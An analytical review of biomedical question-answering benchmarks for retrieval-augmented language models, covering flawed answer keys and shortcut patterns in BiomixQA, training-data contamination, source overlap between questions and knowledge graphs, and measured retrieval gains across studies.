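In a different test, Joy and Su did accept several answers. They reworded questions from GeneTuring, a published set of genomics questions, as "What is the gene related to [disease]?" An answer counted as correct if it matched any gene GeneTuring lists for the disease. This is fairer, although a related gene missing from the list still counts as wrong.

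### Ways to build sounder wrong answers

The simplest remedy is to check each distractor against several databases and discard it if any of them has a link. Suppose p is 0.05 and each of two further databases contains 60% of the true links missing from the first. If their gaps are independent, p falls to about 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008, and the share of questions with a second correct answer falls from 19% to about 3%. The gain is smaller in practice because biomedical databases copy from one another and so share many gaps.

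The check also has to cover more than the gene's name. The signal that Nikkilä and colleagues found lies between CLPTM1L and LINC01511, and LINC01511 is the nearest gene to the variant. A database that assigns variants to the nearest gene would record the signal under LINC01511, so a search for "TERT" would miss it. Builders can avoid this by excluding from the wrong options every gene within, say, 500,000 DNA letters of a known signal. They should also search for each disease's subtypes and wider categories.

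A strict filter would also make the test easier. Text-mined databases link well-known genes to almost every common cancer, so the filter would remove TERT from nearly all cancer questions except those where it is the answer. The remaining distractors would be obscure genes, and a model could often find the answer by picking the only well-known gene. Builders could limit this by choosing distractors that are as well studied as the correct answer but in unrelated diseases, and then checking them by hand.

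A curated refutation is much better evidence that an option is wrong than a missing record is. For example, a builder could ask which of five genes has definitive evidence as a cause of Brugada syndrome. The correct answer would be SCN5A, and the distractors would be four of the 20 genes that the ClinGen panel disputed. Each distractor would be plausible because somebody once published evidence for it, and a model that repeats old papers would do poorly.

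However, few claims have been refuted, and most of those were prominent enough for experts to re-examine. The 20 disputed genes can be combined into 4,845 different sets of four distractors, but the resulting questions would all have the same answer and test little more than one fact. The question's wording also matters. "Disputed" means the evidence for a claim is unconvincing, so the gene is a safe distractor for "has definitive evidence as a cause", but not for "is associated with".

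Accepting several answers suits open questions best. The builder can collect all matching records from several databases and ask experts to judge any model answer that is not on the list. BioASQ's experts similarly review the competing systems' answers after each round and add to the reference answers. This work takes time and can favour the systems that took part, since nobody has judged the unusual answers of later models. Long lists also make guessing easier. In a multiple-choice question, the builder could let the model choose every option that fits, but would still need to be sure whether each of the five options is correct.

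Finally, builders can date the answer key, which is necessary because the evidence changes. For uveal melanoma, Mobuchon and colleagues reported one region in 2017, Mies and colleagues seven in 2025, and D'Mellow and colleagues nine in 2026. A gene from one of the newer regions would have been a reasonable distractor in 2023 but a poor one now. Answers marked correct can also lose support. The region around IP6K1 was one of the seven in 2025, but its signal fell short of the threshold in the larger 2026 analysis, which included most of the same patients.

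Some records already contain the information needed for a dated answer key. In DisGeNET, each variant record for small cell lung cancer lists a source, a year and the article's PubMed number. One quotes a 2018 paper that reports "for the first time" a link between the disease and K3326*, a variant of the gene BRCA2. A test builder who had used BRCA2 as a distractor for the disease in 2016 could find this record by searching for newer entries, and then replace the option.

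The date has to be that of the evidence, not the page. NCBI updated its page for CACNA2D1 in April 2026, but the summary on it dates from November 2014 and still says that mutations in the gene can cause Brugada syndrome. CACNA2D1 is one of the 20 genes that the ClinGen panel disputed in 2018.

A builder can go further and put the date and the source into the question, for example by asking which gene a particular release of DisGeNET links to both diseases. The closed-world assumption then holds, because any gene that the release doesn't link to both is a wrong answer by definition. But the question is now about the contents of a file, so a model with access to the file can look up the answer, while a model without it is unlikely to know the answer, however much genetics it has learned.

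## Can a model score well without knowing the biology?

A model can score well by using shortcuts, which are patterns in a question set that point to the correct option without the fact being tested. When a program builds the questions, shortcuts come from how it chooses the correct answers and the distractors. A model can also score well because it read the questions, or the records behind them, during training. In either case, a high score is not evidence that the model can work with retrieved facts.

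### Four genes in nearly half of the answer keys

A public preview of BiomixQA shows the first 100 of its 306 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 82 ask for a gene and 18 for a variant. Four genes account for 46 of the 100 answers: TERT (16), HLA-B (13), HLA-DQA1 (10) and HLA-DQB1 (7). The 100 questions have only 36 different answers. The other 206 add 16 new ones, so answers probably repeat at least as much there.

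Repeated keys would do little harm if the same genes also appeared often enough as wrong options. With five options, seeing a gene listed doesn't help identify the answer if it is a distractor four times for every time it is the key. These four genes are distractors far less often than that.

| Gene | Times the key | Times a distractor | Share of appearances as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERT | 16 | 7 | 70% |
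| HLA-B | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| HLA-DQA1 | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| HLA-DQB1 | 7 | 4 | 64% |

The program seems to have drawn the wrong options from a much wider pool of genes than the correct answers. If HLA-B is among the options, it is therefore very likely to be correct, whatever the two diseases are.

A simple rule can exploit this by choosing whichever of the four genes is among the options, picking one at random if there are several and guessing if there are none. At least one of the four appears in 57 of the gene questions, and the rule gets about 42 of those right. Guessing on the other 43 adds eight or nine correct answers, for a score of about 51%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. On the full set, without retrieval, Soman and colleagues measured 31% for Llama-2-13b, 63% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 68% for GPT-4.

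That comparison favors the rule, because the four genes were chosen by looking at the correct answers to the same 100 questions. A fairer version uses the first 50 questions to count how often each gene or variant was the correct answer. On the other 50, it chooses the option with the highest count, picks at random between ties, and guesses if no option has a count. It gets 28 questions right and five wrong, has three two-way ties, and guesses on 14, for an expected score of 65%. With only 50 questions, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 76%. Six questions in the second half repeat a disease pair from the first half in reverse order, but the score is still 63% without them.

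A rule that ignores the disease names does about as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did without retrieval. This doesn't show that those models used the same shortcut, since they had no list of earlier answer keys to count. But a model trained on many genetics abstracts may have learned that researchers often report TERT and the HLA genes, and may choose them when it is unsure. If Llama-2-13b did this, it evidently had little success, since it scored well below the rule.

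The possibility changes what a closed-book score means. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share x of the questions and gets a share g of the rest right by other means. Then

score = x + (1 − x)·g, so x = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If GPT-4 guessed blindly when it didn't know the answer (g = 0.2), its score of 68% would mean that it knew 60% of the answers. If it did as well as the four-gene rule on the questions it didn't know (g = 0.51), the same score would mean that it knew only 35%.

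### Smaller flaws in the same questions

Seven of the 100 questions list the same option twice, and in six of them the repeated option is the correct answer. The program may have drawn distractors without removing the correct answer from the pool or checking for repeats. A model could get those six questions right without knowing the biology by choosing the repeated option. Repeats can also lower a model's score. The version that EvalScope distributes lists a single letter as the correct answer, so a model that picks the right gene under the other letter would presumably be marked wrong.

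Sixteen disease pairs appear twice, once in each order, with the same key, so the 100 rows contain 84 distinct questions and the scores look more precise than they are. Some facts also recur in another form. One question asks which gene autoimmune hepatitis shares with collagenous colitis, and the key is HLA-DQA1. Another asks which variant they share, and the key is rs2187668, which lies in HLA-DQA1.

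The stray characters mentioned earlier appear in two questions, after the name "keratinocyte carcinoma". They don't reveal the answer, but they could make it harder for a retrieval system to match the disease.

The position of the key does not give a model a shortcut. If we leave out the six questions with a repeated key, the answer is A in 14 questions, B in 22, C in 17, D in 22 and E in 19. Random shuffling would often produce differences this large.

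### Why well-studied genes dominate

TERT is the most common correct answer partly because it is linked to eight diseases, which allow 28 disease pairs. The visible answers link HLA-B to seven diseases, HLA-DQA1 to six and HLA-DQB1 to five, which allow 21, 15 and 10 pairs. The number of questions for each gene falls in the same order. Random sampling of disease pairs would produce this pattern, although the match is partly built in because a gene that is often the correct answer also has more chances for its linked diseases to appear.

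A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it in a graph. A gene's degree depends on its biology and on how much it has been studied. Large cancer consortia have run many GWAS, and the region around TERT turns up in a lot of them. The HLA genes are central to the immune system, and because linkage disequilibrium around them is strong, one signal can put several of them into a database.

Network researchers use degree as a baseline when they test programs that predict missing edges. They shuffle the graph so that every node keeps its number of edges but gets new partners, and then count how often a given gene and disease end up linked. In a large graph, the chance is roughly

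(degree of the gene × degree of the disease) / (total number of gene–disease edges)

In a graph with 10,000 gene–disease edges, a gene with 20 edges has about a 10% chance of being linked to a disease with 50 edges, and a gene with two edges has about a 1% chance. If a prediction program can't beat these numbers, it has learned which genes have many edges and nothing about the disease. The effect is stronger for questions about a gene that two diseases share, because the gene's number of edges counts twice. The gene with 20 edges is roughly 100 times as likely as the gene with two edges to fit both diseases.

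Question builders can run the same baseline by looking up each option's degree in the source database and always choosing the option with the highest degree. This choice doesn't depend on the answer keys, so they don't need a held-out half.

Even on open questions, which have no options to compare, a model can improve its score by guessing common answers. When a question accepts every matching node, as those of Kim and colleagues do, a model that names a very common side effect or a protein with many drug links is more likely to be right than one that names a rare side effect or a protein with few links.

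### Answers the model has already read

During training, a model can memorise the answer to a particular test question or learn the fact behind it. A memorised answer is useless outside the test. Knowing the fact is real knowledge, but it still undermines a test of retrieval, because the model can answer without the retrieved sentence.

The KG-RAG questions have been easy to find for some time. Soman and colleagues put their test sets in the same public repository as their code. A separate repository for *BiomixQA Dataset* followed on September 5, 2024, and EvalScope, which uses a third public copy, prints one of the questions with its answer in its documentation. Soman and colleagues tested three models released before their November 2023 preprint. Those models are unlikely to have trained on the questions, although they may well have trained on the abstracts behind them. Newer models could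 have trained on both, so any high closed-book score from them would be hard to interpret.

Simple facts can cause the same problem without any leak of the questions. GPT-4o scored 90% on FreebaseQA without the graph, and it may have known more than that, because Zhang and colleagues used exact-match scoring. They attribute the score to the simplicity of the questions. GPT-4o may also have memorised the answers, since FreebaseQA dates from 2019 and its questions are public, and the result can't separate the two explanations. Either way, retrieval could add less than ten percentage points to GPT-4o's score, so FreebaseQA can hardly distinguish a good retrieval system from a mediocre one.

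In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much the date of a model's training data matters. They are not the team behind BioKGBench. They gave three Qwen models, without retrieval, two sets of questions from March 2024 about films and sport. Some of the questions concern facts that change quickly.

| Model | Training data end | Films | Sport | Films, fast-changing facts | Sport, fast-changing facts |
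|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24% | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 44% | 33% | 22% | 27% |

The newest model has fewer than half as many parameters as the others but scores highest. Lin and colleagues argue that better general ability can't explain this, since accuracy on sport questions doubled while the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare answers, rose by only 6.7%. But LMArena ratings have no true zero, so a percentage rise means little. The 84-point gap between the oldest and newest models implies that people would prefer the newer one about 62% of the time, which is a real improvement. The fast-changing questions are better evidence for Lin and colleagues' argument, because training data that end in June 2023 can't cover later events.

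### Writing questions from newer papers

Lin and colleagues address this with HybridRAG-Bench, a program that generates a new test when newer models' training data cover the old one. The user chooses a topic and a period later than the models' training data. The program collects arXiv preprints from that period, and a language model extracts a knowledge graph from them. The program then samples paths through the graph, and a language model writes a question and answer from each path and its supporting passages. An automatic filter removes questions that can't be answered from the evidence or that refer to "this paper".

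Lin and colleagues built three question sets this way, including 1,040 questions on bioinformatics. Three annotators checked 100 questions from each set and judged 92% of the answers correct. Most of the errors involved ambiguous questions or questions with several valid answers.

Without retrieval, seven models scored between 23% and 40% on the bioinformatics questions, which is low but higher than one might expect if the answers appeared only after the models' training. Lin and colleagues' breakdown of Qwen2.5-72B's results by question type helps to explain this. When asked directly, the model got only 7% of the ordinary multi-hop questions right, but it got 41% of the open-ended questions right and 56% of the counterfactual ones, which change a detail and ask how the outcome would differ. These last two types make up 24% of the set and 46% of the model's correct answers. On the other 791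 questions, it scored 16%.

When Lin and colleagues told the model to reason step by step without retrieval, it correctly answered 83% of the counterfactual questions on bioinformatics, 87% of those on AI and 92% of those on governance. Adding retrieved passages lowered the bioinformatics figure to 41%. The program requires cautious answers that stay close to the evidence, and a language model grades them. A careful general answer may therefore pass even if the model has no information about the paper. Lin and colleagues take the result to mean that counterfactual questions mainly test reasoning. Results on these questions are better reported separately when measuring retrieval.

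Choosing new papers doesn't guarantee new facts. A paper from 2026 usually repeats older findings in its introduction, and any model trained on the earlier literature could answer a question built on one of those findings. New papers also stop protecting against this once a newer model trains on them, which is why Lin and colleagues published the program along with the questions.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

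The most direct check for shortcuts is an options-only prompt, which leaves out the disease names and asks the model which of the five genes is the answer to a question it can't see. On 306 questions, a model that guesses at random will nearly always score between 15% and 25%. A higher score means that the options contain clues to the answer. The model may not use those clues when it can also see the diseases, but the result shows how much of its score on the full questions they could explain.

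A related check is to hide only one of the two diseases. A question meant to test two facts should then become much harder. If the score hardly falls, the model needs only one of the facts.

The most-frequent-answer baseline needs only the question file and a few lines of code. Researchers can publish it next to the models' scores, as long as they calculate the answer frequencies on one part of the questions and test on another. For true/false questions, the equivalent is to count the labels. If 200 of the 311 statements were true, a model that always answered "true" would score 64%.

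A closed-book run shows everything the model can do without help, including using shortcuts and recalling memorised answers. Some benchmarks include one from the start. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests each model on 150 questions in two ways. The model either writes a formal query that a program runs on the graph, or answers directly. A model that does well answering directly may know the material or may be guessing cleverly, so this check works best together with the options-only prompt.

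Shortcuts are harder to remove than to find. TERT is the correct answer to 16 of the 82 gene questions, so it would have to be a wrong option in 64 of the other 66 for its appearance to give no clue. That would look absurd, and TERT is linked to so many cancers that it would often be a second correct answer. The builder can instead limit how often each gene is the correct answer, but a limit of two would leave only 37 of the 82 questions. Some of those would also rest on weaker evidence, because when a gene has few recorded links, they are more likely to come from a single doubtful signal.

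Another solution is to write questions in groups of five that share the same five options, with each gene as the key once. The visible questions could supply such a group:

- TERT for lung carcinoma and interstitial lung disease
- PSCA for duodenal ulcer and gastric fundus cancer
- SCN1A for focal epilepsy and epilepsy
- CFH for age-related macular degeneration and kidney disease
- VAV3 for papillary thyroid carcinoma and hypothyroidism

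Any rule that uses only the options gets exactly one of the five right. But these diseases are so different that a little general knowledge, such as that SCN1A is an epilepsy gene, would be enough. The group would be harder if all the diseases came from one field, but then more of the distractors might be correct, and someone would have to check each one.

Benchmark builders can guard against memorised questions by keeping part of the set private, or by giving public questions new distractors and comparing scores on the two versions. If the new distractors are no harder than the old ones, a much lower score on the new version suggests that the model remembered the original.

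Dated records allow a stricter test, but gene–disease databases gain new facts slowly. For uveal melanoma, the 2026 GWAS analysis found at least three regions that the 2025 one had not reported. A benchmark builder could use them to test a model whose training data end before 2026, but would need many diseases to collect even a few hundred such questions. The finding must also be new, not just the record. If a database adds another study that links TERT to lung cancer, a model could have learned the link from earlier studies.

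## How much does retrieval help, and does the gain survive when sources overlap?

Every model that Soman and colleagues tested scored higher with KG-RAG than without it. Joy and Su found the same for BTE-RAG on two sets of gene questions. They wrote one set, about the gene behind a drug's effect. The other set comes from GeneTuring, and its answers are genes related to a given disease. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

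| Questions | Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-RAG, multiple choice | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 53 | 22 |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63 | 79 | 16 |
| | GPT-4 | 68 | 74 | 6 |
| KG-RAG, true/false | Llama-2-13b | 89 | 94 | 5 |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 95 | 8 |
| | GPT-4 | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| BTE-RAG, drug mechanism genes | GPT-4o mini | 51.0 | 75.8 | 24.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 69.8 | 78.6 | 8.8 |
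| BTE-RAG, GeneTuring | GPT-4o mini | 33 | 77 | 44 |
| | GPT-4o | 56 | 80 | 24 |

In each test, the model that did worst without retrieval gained the most. Retrieval narrowed GPT-4o mini's gap to GPT-4o from 19 points to three on the mechanism questions, and from 23 points to three on GeneTuring. GPT-4o mini's input price at the time was about a seventeenth of GPT-4o's, so for these questions a cheap model with the facts in its prompt was nearly as good as an expensive one.

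Soman and colleagues report a 71% gain for Llama-2 on multiple-choice questions, which is its 22-point increase divided by its starting score of 31%. Percentage points are easier to compare across models, since the same 22-point increase would have been a gain of only 32% for GPT-4, which started at 68%.

The true/false scores had little room to rise because all three models already scored between 87% and 90% without retrieval. Guessing would get about half of these questions right if true and false statements are equally common. With retrieval, the models scored within a point of each other. The remaining errors, about 5%, may come from questions whose facts SPOKE lacks or whose answer key is wrong.

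### Right answers that retrieval spoils

Retrieval produced a net gain, but it also made some answers worse. On the 798 mechanism questions, BTE-RAG corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and turned 47 right answers into wrong ones. For GPT-4o, which had fewer wrong answers to correct, it corrected 119 but still turned 49 right answers into wrong ones.

These counts suggest a point at which retrieval stops helping. BTE-RAG corrected 49% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and spoiled 9% of its right ones. If a is the closed-book accuracy and both rates stayed the same for a better model, the gains and losses would cancel when

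0.49 × (1 − a) = 0.09 × a

which gives a of about 0.85. A model that already answered more than 85% of the questions correctly would then do worse with retrieval. The rates would probably change, because the questions that a better model still gets wrong are harder, but that may well lower the share that retrieval corrects.

Joy and Su examined why GPT-4o mini got some questions right on its own but wrong with BTE-RAG. Most of these errors fell into two groups. In one, the system had retrieved the right gene or drug, but the prompt also contained many less specific ones. In the other, BTE's sources lacked the link, so the model had been right from memory and may have switched to a gene that the prompt did mention. Pruning accounted for only some of the errors. The analysis does not cover questions that GPT-4o mini got wrong both with and without retrieval. On the mechanism set, there were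 146 of these, about three quarters of its errors with retrieval.

Retrieval from a less suitable source can lower scores much more. Joy and Su also tested GeneGPT, which lets a language model query databases at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. On the mechanism questions, its two versions scored 43% and 44% with GPT-4o, compared with 70% for GPT-4o alone. Joy and Su describe GeneGPT's results on GeneTuring as intermediate between closed-book answering and BTE-RAG. That is true for GPT-4o, but the differences they report for GPT-4o mini imply GeneGPT scores of 29% and 32%, slightly below the closed-book score of 33%.

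BTE-RAG helped less on the questions about metabolites and drugs, which Joy and Su scored by the similarity of each answer to the key. On the 201 metabolite questions, the number of near-exact answers (similarity of at least 0.90) rose from 28 to 51 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 53 for GPT-4o. These are relative gains of 82% and 77%, but about three quarters of the answers still missed the threshold. On the 842 drug questions, the share of near-exact answers rose from 15.3% to 17.1% for GPT-4o and from 13.1% to 13.7% for GPT-4o mini. A question-by-question comparison showed no systematic advantage for BTE-RAG on the drug questions.

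On metabolite questions, BTE-RAG still did at least as well as the closed-book model after Joy and Su had removed 90% of the retrieved sentences. On drug questions, removing 10% to 20% already weakened the small gain, and removing more than 40% nearly erased it. Joy and Su infer that questions about biological processes need many scattered facts. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that many drugs can treat one disease, so pruning can easily delete the only drug that the answer key accepts.

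### Do stronger models still gain?

Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on BiomixQA with and without retrieval. EvalScope has packaged the questions so that anyone can run them on a current model, but its documentation lists no results. On BioHopR, Kim and colleagues tested models only without retrieval. The best score was 38% on one-hop questions, so models could improve a lot, but the results don't show how much retrieval would help.

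In the closest recent test, retrieval often lowered scores. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, built three knowledge graphs from PubMed abstracts, covering type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and the two together. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions from the combined graph and tested seven models on them, varying which graphs supplied the retrieved facts. When the models retrieved from the combined graph, five of the seven scored lower than without retrieval, although the questions came from that same graph. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83% to 67%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 96% to 89%. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the only two models that scored below 80% without retrieval, gained about five points each.

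This pattern roughly fits the break-even estimate from the BTE-RAG counts, but Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than the estimate predicts. Anuyah and colleagues blame retrieved facts that are related to the question but don't answer it.

Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Thinking, correctly answered 99 and 98 of the 100 questions without retrieval, which left little room for retrieval to improve their scores. On a harder set of 110 questions, about facts that the diabetes and Alzheimer's graphs share, they scored 63% and 70%. Retrieval might have helped on this set, but Anuyah and colleagues did not test these two models with a graph. Among the seven other models, retrieving from both disease graphs raised three scores on the harder set and lowered four.

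Retrieval from text gives similar results. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of medical questions. They compared four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, and two archives of health questions people asked online. The best combination usually beat the score without retrieval by only one or two points, and the choice of model mattered much more than the search method. On three multiple-choice sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83% without retrieval and between 77% and 81% with it.

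Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of the evidence they receive. They may be right, but the retrieved passages may also have lacked the answer. Giving the models the correct passage directly could distinguish between these explanations.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested knowledge-graph retrieval on stronger models. They used PrimeKG, the merged graph behind BioHopR, and MedQA questions, which follow the style of the US medical licensing examination. In one arm, the system searched the graph for names similar to those in the question and fetched their neighbours. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries and corrected them up to twice when they failed.

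| Model | Closed-book | Neighbours from PrimeKG | Queries written by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

None of these differences is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The queries returned something for 82% of the questions, so failed searches do not fully explain the lack of improvement. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru argue that the models already knew the relevant information in PrimeKG. But GPT-4.1 nano did not benefit either, although it got 29% of the questions wrong without retrieval. Examination questions describe a patient and ask for a judgement, and a list of drug and disease links may not help with that.

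Mandarapu and Kunkunuru started from a larger comparison that Vishwanath and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In that study, three general-purpose models outperformed two clinical RAG tools already in use on MedQA, on real questions from clinicians and on HealthBench, which grades answers by criteria that physicians wrote. The tools did no better than a search engine's AI overview. This is the closest to a recent expert evaluation of medical RAG, but it compares whole products, so a tool built on a weaker model can score lower even if retrieval helps that model.

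Vishwanath and colleagues reported a HealthBench score of about 88 for the best general model, but that score almost certainly comes from an easier subset of the benchmark with few and widely agreed criteria. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru repeated the test, GPT-5.2 scored 90.9 on that subset and 46.5 on the full set, where the reference answers scored only about 47.

Retrieval does help strong models on some questions. The best example in these studies is GPT-4o's gain of 24 points on GeneTuring, where the facts concern diseases that few people write about. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's title limits the benefit to facts outside a model's training data, which is probably too strict. The links between genes and inherited diseases are public and widely copied, so GPT-4o probably saw most of them in training, yet it failed to recall nearly half. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may recall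 many more.

### When the questions and the facts share their records

A large gain from retrieval is easiest to achieve when sources overlap, meaning that the questions and the retrieved facts come from the same records. The test then shows whether the system can find a record, but not whether it would help with questions from other sources.

GeneTuring contains the clearest case of overlapping sources. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) took 100 SNPs (variants of a single DNA letter) from an NCBI file and asked which chromosome each one is on. GPT-4o got almost all of these wrong, and web access did not help, probably because few web pages mention rare variants. Shang and colleagues then connected GPT-4o to NCBI's own databases, in a tool called SeqSnap. It got every question right, both in this set and in another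 built from NCBI data, which asked which gene a SNP is associated with. In both sets, the tool looked up the answers in the same source the question writers had used.

Earlier results on GeneTuring have the same explanation. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported an average score of 0.83 on eight GeneTuring tasks with NCBI lookups, against 0.12 for ChatGPT and 0.44 for the new Bing, which could search the web. GeneGPT did far worse elsewhere, falling below the closed-book score on Joy and Su's mechanism questions and scoring 0% on another set of biology questions in *BioRAG* (2024). *BioRAG* attributes this failure to GeneGPT being customised for GeneTuring. A score of exactly 0% may also mean that its output did not fit the expected format.

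Overlap is harder to measure for KG-RAG because Soman and colleagues do not list SPOKE's 41 databases in the main text and the questions come from resources that merge other databases. The known sources still allow a rough comparison.

| Questions come from | Main records behind them | Likely overlap with SPOKE |
|---|---|---|
| DisGeNET | GWAS Catalog, curated databases, text mining | Partial: SPOKE has the GWAS Catalog, but KG-RAG discards text-mined gene–disease links |
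| MONDO | Disease Ontology, OMIM and other vocabularies | High: SPOKE also classifies its diseases with an ontology and uses OMIM |
| SemMedDB | Sentences in PubMed abstracts | Low: SPOKE takes drug treatments from other databases |
| Monarch and ROBOKOP | Many merged databases | Probably high for common genetic variants and inherited diseases |

The multiple-choice questions look especially close to SPOKE's contents. Their most frequent answers, TERT and the HLA genes, are typical GWAS results, and some questions ask for a variant by its catalogue number. If Monarch or ROBOKOP took one of these associations from the GWAS Catalog and SPOKE copied it too, KG-RAG can retrieve the same record that produced the answer key.

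The overlap can't be complete, or the system misses much of what it could find. In the formula from the beginning, r is the share of questions for which retrieval delivers the needed facts, u the share of those that the model answers correctly, and k its accuracy on the rest. Subtracting the closed-book score, and assuming for simplicity that it equals k on every question, gives

gain = r × (u − k)

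GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose 16 points, from 63% to 79%. Even if it never misused a fact (u = 1), retrieval must have returned the needed facts for at least 0.16/0.37, or 43%, of the questions (r). All three models received facts from the same graph through the same search, so r should be about the same for each. If r was 0.43, Llama-2 would have answered about 82% of the questions correctly when it had the facts; if r was 0.9, only 55%. The published scores fit both values, so they don't establish whether KG-RAG's errors come mostly from missing facts or from models ignoring the facts they receive.

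The search in Soman and colleagues' system may well have missed many correct answers. When they tuned the system, they compared its lists of answers with the true lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.67 for questions that name one disease and 0.40 for questions that name two, as every multiple-choice question does.

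For BTE-RAG, Joy and Su name seven of the 61 sources in the main text, including DrugBank and the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), but do not say whether DrugMechDB, the source of their questions, is among the 61. Even if it is not, BTE probably holds the answers to many of the mechanism questions, because DrugBank records which proteins a drug acts on. CTD also takes some of its gene–disease links from OMIM, the source of GeneTuring's gene–disease questions.

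BTE-RAG also had an advantage because its tests supplied the identifier of each drug and disease. But automatic recognition worked for at least 89% of the questions in each set. If the system used the closed-book answer for the rest, GPT-4o mini's gain on the mechanism questions would shrink from 24.8 points to about 22. So the supplied identifiers explain little of the gain, and source overlap could explain much more.

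One of the ten question sets in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' text-based tests happens to overlap with a retrieval collection. It comes from BioASQ, whose experts write their answers from PubMed abstracts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored the open answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, on a scale up to 100. With PubMed as the collection, all five models improved on the BioASQ questions by 2.3 to 7.1 points, and each gained more from PubMed than from any other collection. On the other six sets of open questions, the changes were mostly smaller than one point and often negative. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only 80 BioASQ questions, but the clearest benefit appeared where the collection matched the source of the questions.

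### When finding the record is the job

Testing a lookup tool on facts from its own source can be defended because the tool is supposed to find recorded facts. A geneticist who asks KG-RAG which genes are linked to a disease wants the genes recorded in the databases, with their sources.

Overlap helps when comparing search methods because it rules out gaps in the source as a cause of failure. Soman and colleagues drew 100 retrieval questions from SPOKE, the same graph that the methods searched. KG-RAG found the right context for 97% of them, Cypher-RAG for 75% and a keyword index for 61%. When the names were in lower case, KG-RAG stayed at 97%, the keyword index dropped to 58% and Cypher-RAG dropped to 0%. KG-RAG also used the fewest tokens (word fragments), averaging 3,693 per question against 8,006 for Cypher-RAG and 10,590 for the keyword index.

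Facts can be hard to find even in a collection that is certain to contain them. Taktashov and colleagues built MedHopper for a test whose questions each combine facts from two connected Wikipedia pages, and they deliberately had it search a collection of about 225,000 health-related Wikipedia pages. It gave the exact answer to only 55% of the 1,000 test questions. Their earlier system had reached 43% with the same pages, so the 12-point gain came from better searching and answering.

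But if the task is lookup, a plain database search is a fairer baseline than the closed-book model. The closed-book model has no access to the records, so beating it shows only that they contain information the model lacks. A user would want to know whether the language model adds anything to a plain search. On KG-RAG's retrieval questions, the keyword index and Cypher-RAG serve as that baseline. The 617 published questions have no plain-search baseline, although Soman and colleagues ran Cypher-RAG on them and found that KG-RAG scored higher.

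The gain measured on a test that overlaps with the graph also applies only to questions the graph can answer. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the relevant fact and 60% without it. If the system finds the fact for 95% of the test questions, the gain is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29 points. If only half of real users' questions are about the graph's contents, the gain falls to about 14 points, and to less if irrelevant facts mislead the model on the other half. A useful tool would also recognise when the graph has no answer, but none of the KG-RAG or BTE-RAG tests measures that.

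Shang and colleagues measured whether models abstain when they can't answer, and their overall score counts an abstention as 0 and a completely wrong answer as −1. A model that always guesses can therefore score below one that always abstains. Benchmark builders could apply the same rule to questions about diseases that are not in the graph.

### Tests that separate lookup from the rest

The simplest improvement is to record, for each question, whether the graph contains the needed fact and whether the search put it into the prompt. The results then come in three groups:

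- The fact is not in the graph. The score shows what the model does when retrieval cannot help, and whether irrelevant facts mislead it.
- The fact is in the graph, but the search missed it. The size of this group measures the search.
- The fact is in the prompt. The score shows how well the model uses it.

These counts for BiomixQA would remove the need to guess r and u. Someone could produce the counts by rerunning KG-RAG on the existing questions and searching each context for the answer.

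A related method gives the model the right evidence directly. *BioHarness* (2026) compares many retrieval systems on 19,302 questions and includes tests with no context and with the dataset's gold evidence, where available. The score with gold evidence is roughly the best that a perfect search could achieve. If it is only slightly above the score with no context, better search could add little. When the gap is large, the difference between the gold-evidence score and the real system's score shows how much accuracy is lost to imperfect search.

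Mandarapu and Kunkunuru include an arm with no language model, in which a program looks up the answer in the graph and picks the matching option. They tested this program and four language models on 24 textbook pairs of diseases and drugs and on 80 invented facts that no model could have learned. On the textbook facts, all four models scored 100% with and without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22% and 33% without the graph, about what guessing among four options gives, and 100% with it. The lookup program scored 100% on both sets.

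The invented facts show that the system can pass a fact from the graph to the answer. But the size of the gain comes from the design, since a four-option test that starts at chance and ends at 100% will always show a gain of about 75 points. The questions also come from the same graph that the system searches, so the overlap is total. The lookup program, which uses no language model, reveals this overlap, and anyone building an overlapping test could include such a program. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database in the test, so a result that favoured their product would have deserved some suspicion, but they reported both the null result on MedQA and the lookup program's result.

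The graph was no better than plain text. In a further test with 40 invented facts, putting the source passage straight into the prompt scored 100%, the same as storing the facts in the graph first. The graph did cost less, because the language model had to read each fact only once.

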